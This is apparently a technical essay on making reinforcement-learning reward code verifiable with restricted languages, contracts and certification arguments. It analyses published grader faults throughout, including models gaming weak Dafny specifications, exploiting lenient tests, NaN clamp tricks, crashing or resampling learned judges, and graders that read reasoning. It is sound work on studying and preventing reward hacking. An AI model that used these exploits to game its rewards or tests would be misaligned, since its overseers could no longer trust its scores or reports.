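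Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports a similar problem at OpenAI, where graders had access to chains of thought in some of the training of recent models. OpenAI discovered this when it built an automatic detector and scanned its past training runs.

SPARK's `Global` and `Depends` contracts are designed to catch this kind of fault. If the contract states that the score depends only on the answer, flow analysis reports any use of the reasoning. Lustre gives similar protection because a node can read only its declared inputs. Neither helps if earlier code passes the whole transcript to the grader as "the answer". To prevent that, developers could give answers and transcripts different types and allow only one function to extract an answer from a transcript. Reviewers would then need to check only that function.

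### Tests that misjudge programs

The best-documented graders come from public benchmarks, which measure finished models instead of training them, but their tests would give the same wrong results in training. SWE-bench collects real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and must fix the code without seeing the tests. It succeeds only if every test passes.

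SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 of these tasks, which engineers had already screened for bad tests in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI concludes that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138, or 82 tasks, have tests that reject correct solutions. In 49 of them the tests enforce details of one solution, in 26 they check for functions that the description doesn't mention, and the remaining seven have other problems.

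In one of the 49, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In one of the 26, the description covers only one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check fixes for three. The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the share of bad tasks among all 500 is probably lower than 59.4 per cent. But even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, the share is at least 16 per cent.

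OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor and later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, so an incomplete fix can pass.

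The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, or 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these may have had lenient tests. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered what a strict test required. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Training on tasks like this would reward models for remembering details of the project.

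OpenAI conducted both audits, and a company looks better if the tests its models fail are faulty. But the benchmark page *SWE-bench Verified* from Epoch AI, a separate research organisation, also carries the label "Flawed".

A simple script might have caught the problem with `get_annotation` by reporting every name that the tests use but that occurs in neither the description nor the original code. That would be a decidable rule, much like MISRA's. No such rule can determine whether a test checks for behaviour that nobody requested. A reviewer would have to do that by tracing each test to a requirement, as avionics developers do. Proving that the tests cause no run-time errors wouldn't help, because they already run without errors.

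Lenient graders do more harm in training than in benchmarks, because a system in training tries many answers and repeats whatever scores well. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* examines realistic bugs in graders for mathematics, programs, and requests in JSON, a common data format. The bugs made the graders accept whole groups of wrong answers. Simple search methods found these groups and obtained high rewards with few correct answers. The experiments took place in controlled settings, so they show that such bugs can be exploited but not how common they are.

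Suppose a mathematics grader discards everything except the digits before it compares two answers, so that −12 counts as 12. The program obeys the coding rules and cannot crash, but a contract that allows a reward only if the two numbers are equal would expose the mistake. Coding rules can help with the grader's inputs, though. Python's standard JSON reader accepts "not a number" as a value, although the JSON standard doesn't allow it. MISRA's directive to check values from outside the program would require the developer to handle that value.

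### When the grader is a formal verifier

Models could earn reward for worthless work in three projects that used Dafny's proof tool as a grader, even though a formal verifier should be harder to fool than a set of tests. Dafny is a language with contracts and a proof tool much like SPARK's, and the tool should never accept a false statement.

Yan and colleagues gave models a program without its specification and asked them to supply the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. At first, the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and the verifier accepted it. The models learned to leave out any clause that was hard to prove. For example, one program searches a square grid for a princess and returns her position. The reference specification requires the position to lie inside the grid and the princess to be there. The trained model's postcondition was true of the program,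 but it required only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than the size of the grid.

As a remedy, the researchers added a "subset reward" for specifications at least as strong as the reference. Let P be a precondition and Q a postcondition. The verifier has to prove two statements:

P_ref ⇒ P_new

P_ref ⇒ (Q_new ⇒ Q_ref)

The first ensures that the new specification covers every input the reference covers. The second ensures that any result the new specification allows is also allowed by the reference. If the reference required the exact average, the weak postcondition for `Average` would therefore earn no subset reward.

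For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the results on 512 programs outside the training data were as follows.

| Training | Verifier accepts | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Then reward for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Then reward for verification, plus subset reward | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding verification alone raised the acceptance rate by 30 percentage points but the share of strong specifications by only three. The subset reward raised acceptance by less but produced many more strong specifications. In the smallest model, rewarding verification alone raised acceptance from 33.6 to 92.8 per cent, but the share of strong specifications rose only from 18.0 to 20.7 per cent.

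The subset reward only requires a specification to be at least as strong as its reference. For the grid search, the researchers present a specification from the improved training as strictly stronger than the reference because it also covers a grid without a princess. As printed, one of its clauses applies if both coordinates are −1 and the other if neither is. Neither clause applies to a position with row −1 and column 5, so that position satisfies the specification wherever the princess is.

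Huang and colleagues tried to avoid depending on a reference. They ran each program on various inputs, recorded the outputs, and had a language model propose plausible wrong outputs, which a good specification should reject. For a function that returns the largest element of an array, the correct output for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] is 5, and the wrong ones might be 3, 14 and 100. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects 3 but allows 14 and 100.

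The reward had four parts:

r = 0.05 (readable) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × share of wrong outputs rejected

A specification had to pass each stage to reach the next. Under this formula alone, the postcondition `true` would receive a reward of 0.50, while a serious attempt that failed verification would receive 0.20. The researchers therefore gave zero reward to vacuous specifications. They also gave zero to any answer that altered the program or contained an `assume` statement, Dafny's equivalent of SPARK's `pragma Assume`.

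One of their examples is a function that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference specification requires that such an item exist if the function returns true, but doesn't constrain a result of false, and it rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained with a reward like that of Yan and colleagues added a clause about the first item in the list. Its specification rejected only five of the eight, but was already stronger than the reference, so the model could earn no more reward by improving it. The model trained on wrong outputs specified that the result is true exactly when a matching item exists, which rejected all eight.

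The overall gains were smaller. On 232 longer programs not used in training, the specifications from a model with 7 billion parameters rejected 18.2 per cent of the wrong outputs before reinforcement learning and 24.3 per cent after it, compared with 17.6 per cent with the reference-based reward. The share that passed verification rose from about 5.4 to 10.4 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent with the reference-based reward. Huang and colleagues ran both kinds of training themselves, and their main measure is the same as their reward. But their method also did better on the measure that Yan and colleagues introduced, with 5.9 per cent of specifications at least as strong as the reference, against 3.0 per cent with the reference-based reward.

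They also trained a smaller model without the reward for verification. Its specifications rejected 29.4 per cent of the wrong outputs instead of 22.2 per cent, but fewer of the specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning. This makes sense because all the tests are wrong outputs, so a specification that rejects everything, including the correct output, passes every test. The tests only stop specifications from allowing too much, so the verifier is needed to stop them from rejecting too much.

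Both projects reward a description of what the program does, which may differ from what it should do. If a brake controller rounds a slip of 20.5 per cent down to 20, the specification that scores highest on either measure includes the rounding error.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis at MIT, reversed the task by giving the model a specification and having it write the program. The model's average reward on test problems rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, though this includes partial credit for programs that compiled but did not pass verification. The grader gave nothing to answers that changed the contract or switched off verification, but some specifications still allowed shortcuts. One task's postcondition required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned zero earned full reward.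 Another specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. That program is correct, but the task did not test whether the model could work out the solution.

Tan had another language model rate the 2,334 tasks in a larger collection, and kept 1,149. In a new training run on these, the average reward peaked at 24.7 per cent and ended at 9.7 per cent. The new tasks were also harder and came from more sources, so the drop from 58.1 per cent doesn't measure how much of the first result was spurious. Tan's diagnosis of the first run rests on only five problems whose answers the system had logged. A later run ended with 31.1 per cent of the tasks verified, but it used a larger model and allowed four attempts per task.

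A contract cannot correct these faults, because the contract itself is too weak. Coding rules can exclude only the crudest cases, such as a postcondition of `true`. The rules work better against `assume` statements. Huang and colleagues rejected these statements, which in effect restricted the trained model to a subset of Dafny.

### Faults by technique

The table gives a judgement for each fault, based on what the techniques can do in general. Nobody has rerun these projects in a restricted language.

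| Fault | Coding rule | Proof of no run-time errors | Contract | Stream language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped sign in the reward | No | No | Yes, if it states the formula and the flip is inside the function | No |
| Grader reads the model's reasoning | No | No | Yes, if the reasoning is a separate input | Yes, on the same condition |
| Grader accepts wrong answers | Sometimes, for invalid inputs | Rarely | Yes, if it defines a correct answer | No |
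| Tests require a name that the task doesn't mention | Yes, with a purpose-built check | No | No | No |
| Tests check more or less than the task requires | No | No | Only if a full specification replaces the tests | No |
| Specification too weak | Only the crudest cases | No | No | No |
| Answer tells the verifier to skip a proof | Yes | No | No | No |

This sample is small and unrepresentative. It contains only faults that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and several come from researchers who were looking for weaknesses in graders. It probably understates the value of proofs against run-time errors. If reward code crashes, training stops and a developer fixes the fault without publishing it. A division that silently produces "not a number" may never be noticed.

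## Which language restrictions could carry over to reward code?

All three ways of restricting a language could carry over to reward code, but they would guarantee different things. A checked subset of Python would make rewards repeatable. Contracts would limit the size of each reward and the variables it may depend on. With a stream language, developers could also prove statements about a whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish), such as the maximum total reward an agent can receive.

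### A checked subset of Python

Developers could follow MISRA's example by keeping Python, banning the features that make reward code hard to check, and recording a justification for each exception. Nobody seems to have published such a subset for reward code. It might start with these rules:

| Rule | Can a tool decide it from the text? | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| No `while` loops and no recursion | Yes, if programs may call functions only by their own names | A calculation that never ends |
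| No access to the clock, files, network or random numbers | Yes, with a list of permitted libraries | Different rewards for the same behaviour |
| No changes to global variables | Partly, because a function can change a global list through another name | One episode affecting the rewards in the next |
| No `except` clause that catches every error | Yes | A crash that counts as a pass |
| Every reward is a finite number | No | "Not a number" reaching the training program |

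The fourth rule is for graders that run a model's code. If such a grader catches every error and reports success unless a test has failed, a submission that crashes the test program passes. Whether code follows the last rule is undecidable, but a cruder rule would do. Every reward function could be required to end by calling a standard function that stops if a value isn't finite, and a tool would then only have to look for the call.

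The closest existing language is Starlark, a restricted dialect of Python that Google designed for Bazel, its tool for building large programs. According to *Starlark Language*, an older version of Bazel's documentation, Starlark bans recursion and reassigning global variables, and programs loop over a dictionary's entries in a fixed order. Once a file has loaded, its values freeze, and trying to change them causes a run-time error. In that version, integers have 32 bits, and Bazel stops with an error if one overflows. *What is Starlark?*, an overview by an outside developer, adds that programs cannot access files, the network, the time or random numbers.

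With these restrictions, the same inputs always give the same output, so a developer who finds a suspiciously high reward could rerun the calculation and get the same number. Because values are frozen, a reward function that needs memory can't store it in a global variable between steps. It has to take the old memory as an argument and return the new memory with the reward. A Lustre compiler produces code in the same form.

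Starlark has no `while` loop either, so every program ends, though not necessarily soon. A 100-round loop that doubles a one-element list each time would need room for 2¹⁰⁰ elements, so banning endless loops doesn't usefully limit memory.

Moving to Starlark would take a lot of work, because most reward code depends on numerical libraries that Starlark lacks. Google's *Starlark in Go* explains that the application running the Starlark code may add its own functions. These could include numerical functions, but they could also read the clock, so someone would have to check each one. Using a checker for ordinary Python would take less work. Developers could keep their libraries, treat them as adopted code, and record deviations where they need to break a rule. For example, they could record a deviation for a grader that saves time by running a random sample of the tests, on condition that the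 grader takes the random seed as an input.

I expect a subset like this to save some debugging, but it would accept a reward with a flipped sign and most of the other documented faults.

### Contracts on the reward

A SPARK contract can state both the range of a reward and what it may depend on. Suppose a function pays an agent for reaching a goal, unless it has already paid:

```ada
function Step_Reward (At_Goal, Paid : Boolean) return Integer
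  with Global => null,
       Post   => Step_Reward'Result in 0 .. 10;
```

With `Global => null`, the reward can depend only on the two parameters, not on the agent's reasoning or the file that stores the tests.

A dependency contract could have caught the faulty speed estimate in the simulated car. If the contract had allowed the speed function to read only the simulator's true speed, flow analysis would have reported that it used the wheel speeds. But to write that contract, someone would first have had to realise that the measurement should not depend on the wheels. And as with a grader that receives the whole transcript, the contract doesn't help if the function receives the simulator's entire state as one object.

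These proofs need a language with a prover. A team that uses Python could write the reward function in SPARK or Dafny and call it from Python, or settle for checking the range at run time. Run-time checks suit reward code better than brake controllers, because stopping a training run at a bad reward usually wastes only some computing time.

Even a range check is easy to get wrong. A programmer who wants to keep a reward r between −10 and 10 might write one of these lines:

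```python
reward = max(-10, min(10, r))
reward = max(-10, min(r, 10))
```

The two lines look equivalent but give different results when r is "not a number" (NaN): the first gives 10 and the second gives −10. In Python, `<` and `>` comparisons with NaN are always false, and `min` and `max` keep their first argument unless a later one compares as smaller or larger. An agent that can make the calculation return NaN would get the highest possible reward from the first line. The check should reject NaN before it compares anything.

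A run-time check can't establish which inputs the reward depends on, because one run doesn't show what the reward would have been with other inputs. Developers can test whether it depends on the model's reasoning by changing the reasoning, keeping the answer the same, and comparing the scores.

A limit on each reward also limits the total, but only weakly. An agent that can receive up to 10 per step can receive up to 1,000 in an episode of 100 steps.

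### A stream language and a goal that pays once

Suppose designers want to pay an agent 10 for reaching a goal. The episode has 100 steps, numbered 0 to 99, and the agent arrives at step 20. Here are three ways to write the reward in Lustre:

```
node EveryStep (at_goal: bool) returns (reward: int);
let
  reward = if at_goal then 10 else 0;
tel

node EachEntry (at_goal: bool) returns (reward: int);
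var was_there: bool;
let
  was_there = false -> pre at_goal;
  reward = if at_goal and not was_there then 10 else 0;
tel

node Once (at_goal: bool) returns (reward: int);
var paid: bool;
let
  paid = false -> pre (paid or at_goal);
  reward = if at_goal and not paid then 10 else 0;
tel
```

In the last node, `paid` is true if the agent was at the goal in any earlier step. Training would encourage different behaviour in each case:

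| Node | Best behaviour after step 20 | Steps that pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `EveryStep` | Stay at the goal | 20 to 99 | 800 |
| `EachEntry` | Step out and back in | 20, 22, 24 and so on to 98 | 400 |
| `Once` | Anything | 20 | 10 |

All three pass the compiler's four checks and use a fixed amount of memory, at most one stored truth value and a flag for the first step. Neither property affects whether the agent should get 800 or 10.

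Nor is 800 necessarily a mistake. With `EveryStep`, an agent that arrives at step 50 gets only 500, so the agent has a reason to hurry, whereas `Once` pays the same at step 20 as at step 99. The designers have to say which they want. If they want the agent to earn 10 at most, they can write an observer:

```
node Check (reward: int) returns (ok: bool);
var total: int;
let
  total = reward + (0 -> pre total);
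  ok = total <= 10;
tel
```

A model checker would find that `EveryStep` exceeds the limit after two steps at the goal, and that `EachEntry` exceeds it after three steps, when the agent enters the goal, leaves and enters again. For `Once`, the limit can be proved by induction.

Let Tₙ be the total after step n, and let Pₙ be true if the program has paid by then. An obvious attempt is to assume that Tₙ is at most 10 and show that Tₙ₊₁ is too. This fails, because the assumption allows a total of 10 with nothing paid yet, and the next payment would make it 20. No real episode gets into that state. Assuming that the total was within the limit for several steps in a row doesn't help either, since an agent that stays away from the goal can remain in the impossible state for any number of steps. (A tool that also excludes repeated states can get around this.)

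The engineer needs a stronger statement that connects the total to the memory:

Tₙ = 10 if Pₙ is true, and Tₙ = 0 if Pₙ is false.

Before the first step the program has paid nothing and the total is 0, so the statement is true. If it is true before some step, there are three cases:

1. The program has already paid. The reward is 0, so the total stays at 10.
2. The program hasn't paid, and the agent isn't at the goal. The reward is 0, so the total stays at 0 and the program still hasn't paid.
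3. The program hasn't paid, and the agent is at the goal. The reward is 10, so the total goes from 0 to 10 and the program has now paid.

The statement is still true after the step in each case, so the total is always 0 or 10. The proof holds for any actions the agent takes and for episodes of any length. It also shows that the total is exactly 10 once the agent has reached the goal. This is worth requiring separately, because a program that never gives any reward would satisfy the upper limit.

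The proof covers only one episode. If the training program doesn't reset the memory between episodes, `Once` gives its reward in the first episode and never again. If the program runs many episodes in parallel, each needs its own copy of the memory. The agent should also be able to see whether it has already received the reward, since otherwise it can't tell why the same action in the same place sometimes earns 10 and sometimes nothing.

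The main drawback of a stream language is that many rewards can't be expressed in it. Lustre suits rewards for robots and games, where each step produces a few numbers, but not graders that read text of arbitrary length.

### Languages made for rewards

Several research groups have designed small languages for writing rewards, mostly to make learning faster. They rarely aimed to check the rewards, but the languages' restrictions make some checks possible.

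*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes rewards as finite state machines. In one example, an agent in an office should fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations. A labelling function turns each move into a set of events, such as "coffee". The machine's current state and these events determine its next state and the reward. This task needs one state for "no coffee yet", one for "has coffee" and a final state, and the agent receives a reward of 1 on delivery.

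A reward machine can express any reward that depends only on the current move, and any that depends on the history in a way a regular expression can describe. It can't count visits without limit, because it has finitely many states. In experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues found faster learning and better results in both grid worlds and continuous tasks.

The goal reward is easy to check in this form. `EveryStep` becomes a single state with a loop that adds 10. `EachEntry` has two states, "outside" and "inside", and each round trip between them adds 10. `Once` also has two states, "unrewarded" and "rewarded", but it can't return from the second to the first. The total reward is unlimited exactly when the machine can reach a loop that adds more than zero per round, which a standard graph algorithm can detect. If there is no such loop, a similar algorithm computes the largest total. The check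 treats every sequence of events as possible, so it may raise false alarms about sequences that can't occur.

SPECTRL, by Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, is closer to a programming language. The user writes, for example:

```
achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)
```

This tells a robot to go to q and then to p without entering region O or running out of fuel. The compiler turns it into a finite-state monitor with real-valued registers that record how well the robot met each condition. The monitor can stay in a state but can never return to one it has left. The robot gets one reward, based on the whole episode, so it can't collect reward twice for the same sub-goal. Jothimurugan and colleagues mention repeated rewards as one of the difficulties of writing such reward functions by hand.

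SPECTRL also gives partial credit for unfinished episodes. The reward for these is

closeness + 2C × (d − D) + L

Closeness measures how near the robot came to its next stage, and C is a declared limit on the size of that number. d is the number of transitions from the start to the robot's current stage, D is the length of the longest path through the monitor, and L is a declared lower limit on the reward for finishing. With C = 10, D = 2 and L = 0, an episode that ends in the first stage gets between −50 and −30, one that ends in the second gets between −30 and −10, and a finished episode gets more than 0. These ranges don't overlap, and Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that partial credit never reverses the order of two episodes.

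The proof assumes that values stay within their declared limits. If a faulty distance function returns a closeness of 50 in the first stage, the robot gets 50 − 40 = 10. In the example above, finishing earns at most 1, so the robot would do better to exploit the fault than to finish.

Jothimurugan and colleagues report success rates of at least 97 per cent on every task in their benchmark. But on the two longest navigation tasks, only four of the five training runs came close to 100 per cent, and the published learning curves omit the best and worst run for each task.

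SPECTRL is based on temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". An older method scores an episode directly by how well it satisfies a formula. For "eventually reach the goal", the score is the best value reached at any step, so waiting at the goal earns nothing extra. The older method worked about as well as SPECTRL in at least some runs of the simpler tasks, but it did badly on three tasks where the right move depends on where the robot has already been, because the trained controller had no memory.

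Formulas without a time limit are harder to learn from. Delgrange (2026) notes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that learning from general formulas of linear temporal logic is intractable. For example, a policy that collides once in a million steps will eventually break the rule "always avoid collisions", but a training run of 10,000 steps would probably not reveal this, and a run of any length would miss collisions that are rare enough. Delgrange recommends learnable logics that give less weight to the distant future and keep much of the expressive power.

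### More memory, fewer answers

Some tasks need more memory than a finite state machine has. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, from which the machine can read and remove only the top item. In the paper's main example, an agent has to find treasure in a maze and return by the same route. The machine stores each move on the stack on the way in and checks the agent's moves against the stack on the way out.

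An agent that sees the whole stack could encounter about 1.5 trillion different stacks, given four directions and a path into the maze of up to 20 moves. An agent that sees only the top item has to distinguish just four directions and an empty stack, which is enough to retrace a path. In the experiments, the agent that saw only the top item learned the task in mazes of up to 20 × 20 squares, while the one that saw the whole stack learned it only in the 5 × 5 maze.

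*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) uses counters instead of a stack. In the paper's office task, an agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each item, and delivers everything. The counting machine needs three non-final states, however much mail there is. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each combination of stage and count. Bester and colleagues had to generate those machines with complex algorithms, and found them difficult to specify and verify.

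A specification in the Runtime Monitoring Language can store values and compare them. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, set a task in which the agent reads a number N and later has to visit a square N times. Their agents learned it for every N up to 10. Counting automata failed above 3, but the researchers had built them only for numbers up to 3. The comparison still shows that stored values are convenient, since the same specification covers every N.

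A second experiment supports letting the agent see the reward's memory. With N fixed at 1, agents that could see the monitor's state learned the task, but agents without access to it did not learn the task reliably in 1,000 episodes.

| Language | Memory | Can a tool find the largest total reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machines | A finite number of states | Yes |
| SPECTRL | States without loops, and numeric registers | Yes, if the declared limits are true |
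| Temporal logic | None in the formula; a finite number of states after translation | Yes, if the machine it is translated into pays fixed amounts |
| Pushdown reward machines | States and one stack | Yes, though the method is more complicated |
| Counting reward automata | States and counters | Not in general, with two or more counters |
| Runtime Monitoring Language | Stored values of any size | Probably not in general |

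The table assumes that the machines give fixed rewards and that any sequence of events can occur. For one stack, the answer follows from Parikh's theorem, which describes how often each step can occur in a run of such a machine. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so by Rice's theorem no tool can decide the question for every counting automaton. A specification that can raise, lower and test two stored numbers can do what a two-counter machine does, although Donnelly and colleagues call decidability an open question for their language.

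This matters less for reward code than for general software, because most episodes have a fixed length. Bester and colleagues point out that a counter can't exceed the number of steps multiplied by the largest increase per step. In an episode of 100 steps, two counters that go up by at most 1 per step have 101 × 101 combinations of values. A two-counter machine with three states therefore has about 30,000 cases, which a computer can check in moments, while a one-stack machine has far too many possible stacks to list.

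This bound holds if the machine moves once per step, but a counting automaton can also make moves that read no input, so a counter can go up many times within one step. This happened when Varricchione and colleagues made a counting automaton store the path through their maze as a number in base four. The number grew exponentially with the length of the path, and the machine needed exponentially many moves to update it. With one learning method the automaton succeeded only in the smallest maze, and with the other it succeeded in none, probably in part because episodes ended when they took too long. A language for rewards should therefore allow only one move per step, much as Scade allows only one transition per cycle.

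Restricting memory can also make reward code harder to read. Delgrange warns that reward machines can become large enough to impede verification. A person can review three states and two counters, but probably not several hundred generated states. For episodes of fixed length, I prefer bounded counters to a pure finite state machine.

Readable specifications can still be wrong. In another of Donnelly and colleagues' tasks, the agent sees the letter A several times and then B. If it has seen A fewer than three times, it should go to C next, and otherwise to D. The printed specification swaps the branches, so after three or more As it requires C. The researchers used it only to count branches, so their results aren't affected, but training with it would have rewarded the wrong behaviour in every episode. Bester and colleagues make a similar slip with one of their machines, labelling a transition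 in the middle of the task with a reward of 0 but giving it a reward of 1 in the explanation. If a programmer followed the explanation, the agent would earn a total of 2 instead of 1, and an observer that limits the total to 1 would catch the error.

### Simulators and learned judges

Many useful rewards depend on components that no restricted language can contain. A robot's reward may come from a physics simulator with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. An essay may get its score from another language model. A restricted language that had to exclude these components would be useless for most of today's training.

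The best reply is to restrict only a small core. The core decides what earns a reward, how much and how often. It obtains everything else through outside calls, and the developers declare the range of each. In an invented notation, the declaration for a learned judge might read:

```
outside judge (answer: text) returns (score: int in 0 .. 5)
  calls:      1 per episode
  time limit: 30 seconds
  on failure: score 0, and save the answer for review
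```

Ordinary code calls the judge, checks that the score is a whole number from 0 to 5, and passes it to the core. If the core also adds 10 for reaching the goal, a tool can prove that the total is at most 15, whichever judge is used.

The languages above already have borders like this. In a reward machine, the labelling function lies outside the machine. SPECTRL lets users define basic conditions as arbitrary functions, and its proof about partial credit relies on declared limits on their values. Starlark programs call functions from the application that runs them, and Scade projects import functions from C. Reward code would add a check on every value that crosses the border, so that a value outside its declared limits stops the program instead of silently invalidating a proof.

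If scores ranged from −5 to 5 and a failed call to the judge counted as 0, an agent that expected −5 would gain by crashing the judge. Counting a failed call as the lowest possible score is safer, though it is unfair to the agent when the network caused the failure.

A range check can't detect an undeserved score that falls within the range. If the judge gives 5 to a confident but false answer, the core passes it on. The declared range only limits how much such a fault can add to the reward. Even 5 out of 15 may be too much if fooling the judge is easy and reaching the goal is hard.

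Learned judges may also give the same answer different scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends ordinary reward machines, which can't express noisy rewards, so that each transition's reward is drawn from a probability distribution. An agent can easily exploit noise if it can try again. If a bad answer has a 10 per cent chance of a top score, an agent that may submit it ten times and keep the best result has a 65 per cent chance of getting one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The core can prevent this by allowing only one call to the judge, though the score from that call may still be wrong.

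The labelling function can be wrong too. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives an example in which the goal region includes a blocked room that traps any agent entering it. The paper's tool, AutoSpec, compares successful and failed attempts and removes the part of the region that causes failures. This raised the success rate from 15 to 85 per cent. In a much larger environment with 100 rooms, the success rate rose from about 20 to 60 per cent and the running time from about 240 to 390 seconds.

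AutoSpec only makes a SPECTRL specification stricter, so anything that satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. It can therefore help when a specification is too vague to learn from, but it can't correct one that requires the wrong thing. It also needs some successful attempts to learn from, and it could do nothing when used with a learning method that produced none for several stages. Ambadkar and colleagues add that no method can find every useful refinement, because whether a given policy meets a specification is undecidable in general. A tool can compute the maximum reward that a reward machine could give, but not whether a trained agent will reach the goal.

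The guarantees apply only until the core returns its result. Training programs often rescale rewards, combine them with other terms, or subtract an average before using them. If one of these steps flips the sign, the agent learns to avoid the goal, even though the core never returns more than 15.

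## Which certification arguments could carry over to reward code?

The argument for certified control software has five premises, which concern the software's requirements, the code's conformity to those requirements, the code's meaning, its translation and its environment. The premises about meaning and translation carry over to reward code almost unchanged, but the other three need new kinds of evidence. Reward code also needs a sixth premise, that the trained system does what the code rewards, which the argument for a brake controller doesn't need.

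### Requirements for a reward

Certifiers check control code against a separate requirements document, but a reward function is often the only precise statement of what its designers want. Suppose a grader gives a mathematics model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and deducts 0.001 for every word. A correct answer of 1,000 words scores 0, the same as a blank answer. A reviewer who has only the code cannot tell whether the designers intended that.

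Developers can avoid this by settling the safety requirements before anyone designs the reward. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) describe a method that works this way, AMLAS-RL, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions. The 20-step limit comes from a hazard study, so it doesn't depend on how anyone later writes the reward.

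In each step, the vehicle's reward is β times the distance by which it gets closer to the goal, minus a penalty for unsafe zones and collisions. The printed formula sets the collision penalty at −10, and subtracting −10 adds 10, so the vehicle would be rewarded for crashing. The same mistake would give it a reward of 50 for parking in an unsafe zone for all 500 steps of a training episode. This is probably a misprint, since the trained vehicle crashed in fewer than 8 per cent of the tests. But a reader can recognise the mistake only because the paper also states in words that the vehicle should avoid collisions.

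The formal properties for the verification team contain a similar error. The codes for "collision" and "goal" seem to be swapped, so the printed properties require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions and arrival at the goal in at most 10 per cent. Even formal requirements therefore need their own review.

With separate requirements, a reviewer can also check whether the right missions earn more reward. Suppose the formula's sign is corrected, β is 1, and the vehicle starts 3 units from the goal. Over a mission, the rewards for getting closer add up to 3 minus the vehicle's final distance from the goal, because the distances in between cancel out.

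| Mission | Within the limits? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 20 steps in unsafe zones | Yes | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Arrives after 21 steps in unsafe zones | No | 3 − 2.1 = 0.9 |
| Hits the obstacle just before the goal | No | about 3 − 10 = −7 |
| Stops half a unit short, having avoided all unsafe zones | No | 2.5 |

The last vehicle never arrives, yet it earns more reward than the first, which stays within every limit. If the only quick route leads through unsafe zones, training may produce a vehicle that stops short. A bonus of more than 2 for arriving would correct the ranking. For a small restricted core, a tool could prove that every acceptable mission earns more than every unacceptable one from the same starting point.

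Some aims are too vague for such a rule. For example, nobody can define a helpful answer in SPARK. Developers can still collect pairs of answers, have people agree on the better one in each pair, and require the reward to rank them the same way. The pairs are a weak specification, so they still allow shortcuts that none of them covers.

### Meaning and translation

Like reviewers of brake code, reviewers of reward code need each program to have a single meaning, so the same language restrictions are useful. However, training makes one kind of ambiguity more harmful.

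Computers round fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In Python, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. This will hardly ever affect a brake controller that compares wheel slip with a threshold.

Some training methods, however, compare each answer with a group of answers to the same question. They subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers deserve the same reward but rounding makes one reward larger by a ten-millionth, that answer gets 1.73 after the division and the others get −0.58. They would get the same values if only that answer had been correct. Developers can prevent this by using whole-number rewards or by adding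 a small constant to the standard deviation.

Translation is easier to check for reward code than for a brake controller, because training can usually wait for the check. Developers can save a sample of cases and recompute their rewards with a second program instead of qualifying the Python interpreter. If one reward in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 5,000 has a 99.3 per cent chance of including at least one wrong reward (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). The comparison should use the final reward that the training program used, after any rescaling, so that it also catches a sign that flips after the reward function returns.

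### Inputs that training selects

The premise about the environment changes the most for reward code. A brake controller's inputs come mostly from physical processes. If it mishandles one brake application in a million, it will probably still mishandle about one in a million ten years later, because driver behavior and road conditions don't shift toward the inputs that trigger the fault.

Training searches for answers that score well, so it can turn a rare fault in the grader into normal behaviour. Suppose a grader wrongly gives full marks to one answer in a million, and the model makes 10,000 attempts in each round of training. Within 100 rounds, the model has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one such answer. If each round then doubles the odds of such an answer, these answers will make up about half of the total after another 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Real training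 is less regular than this. *CoT Monitoring* reports that as OpenAI researchers scaled up reinforcement learning, agents discovered more complex reward hacks that were harder to detect.

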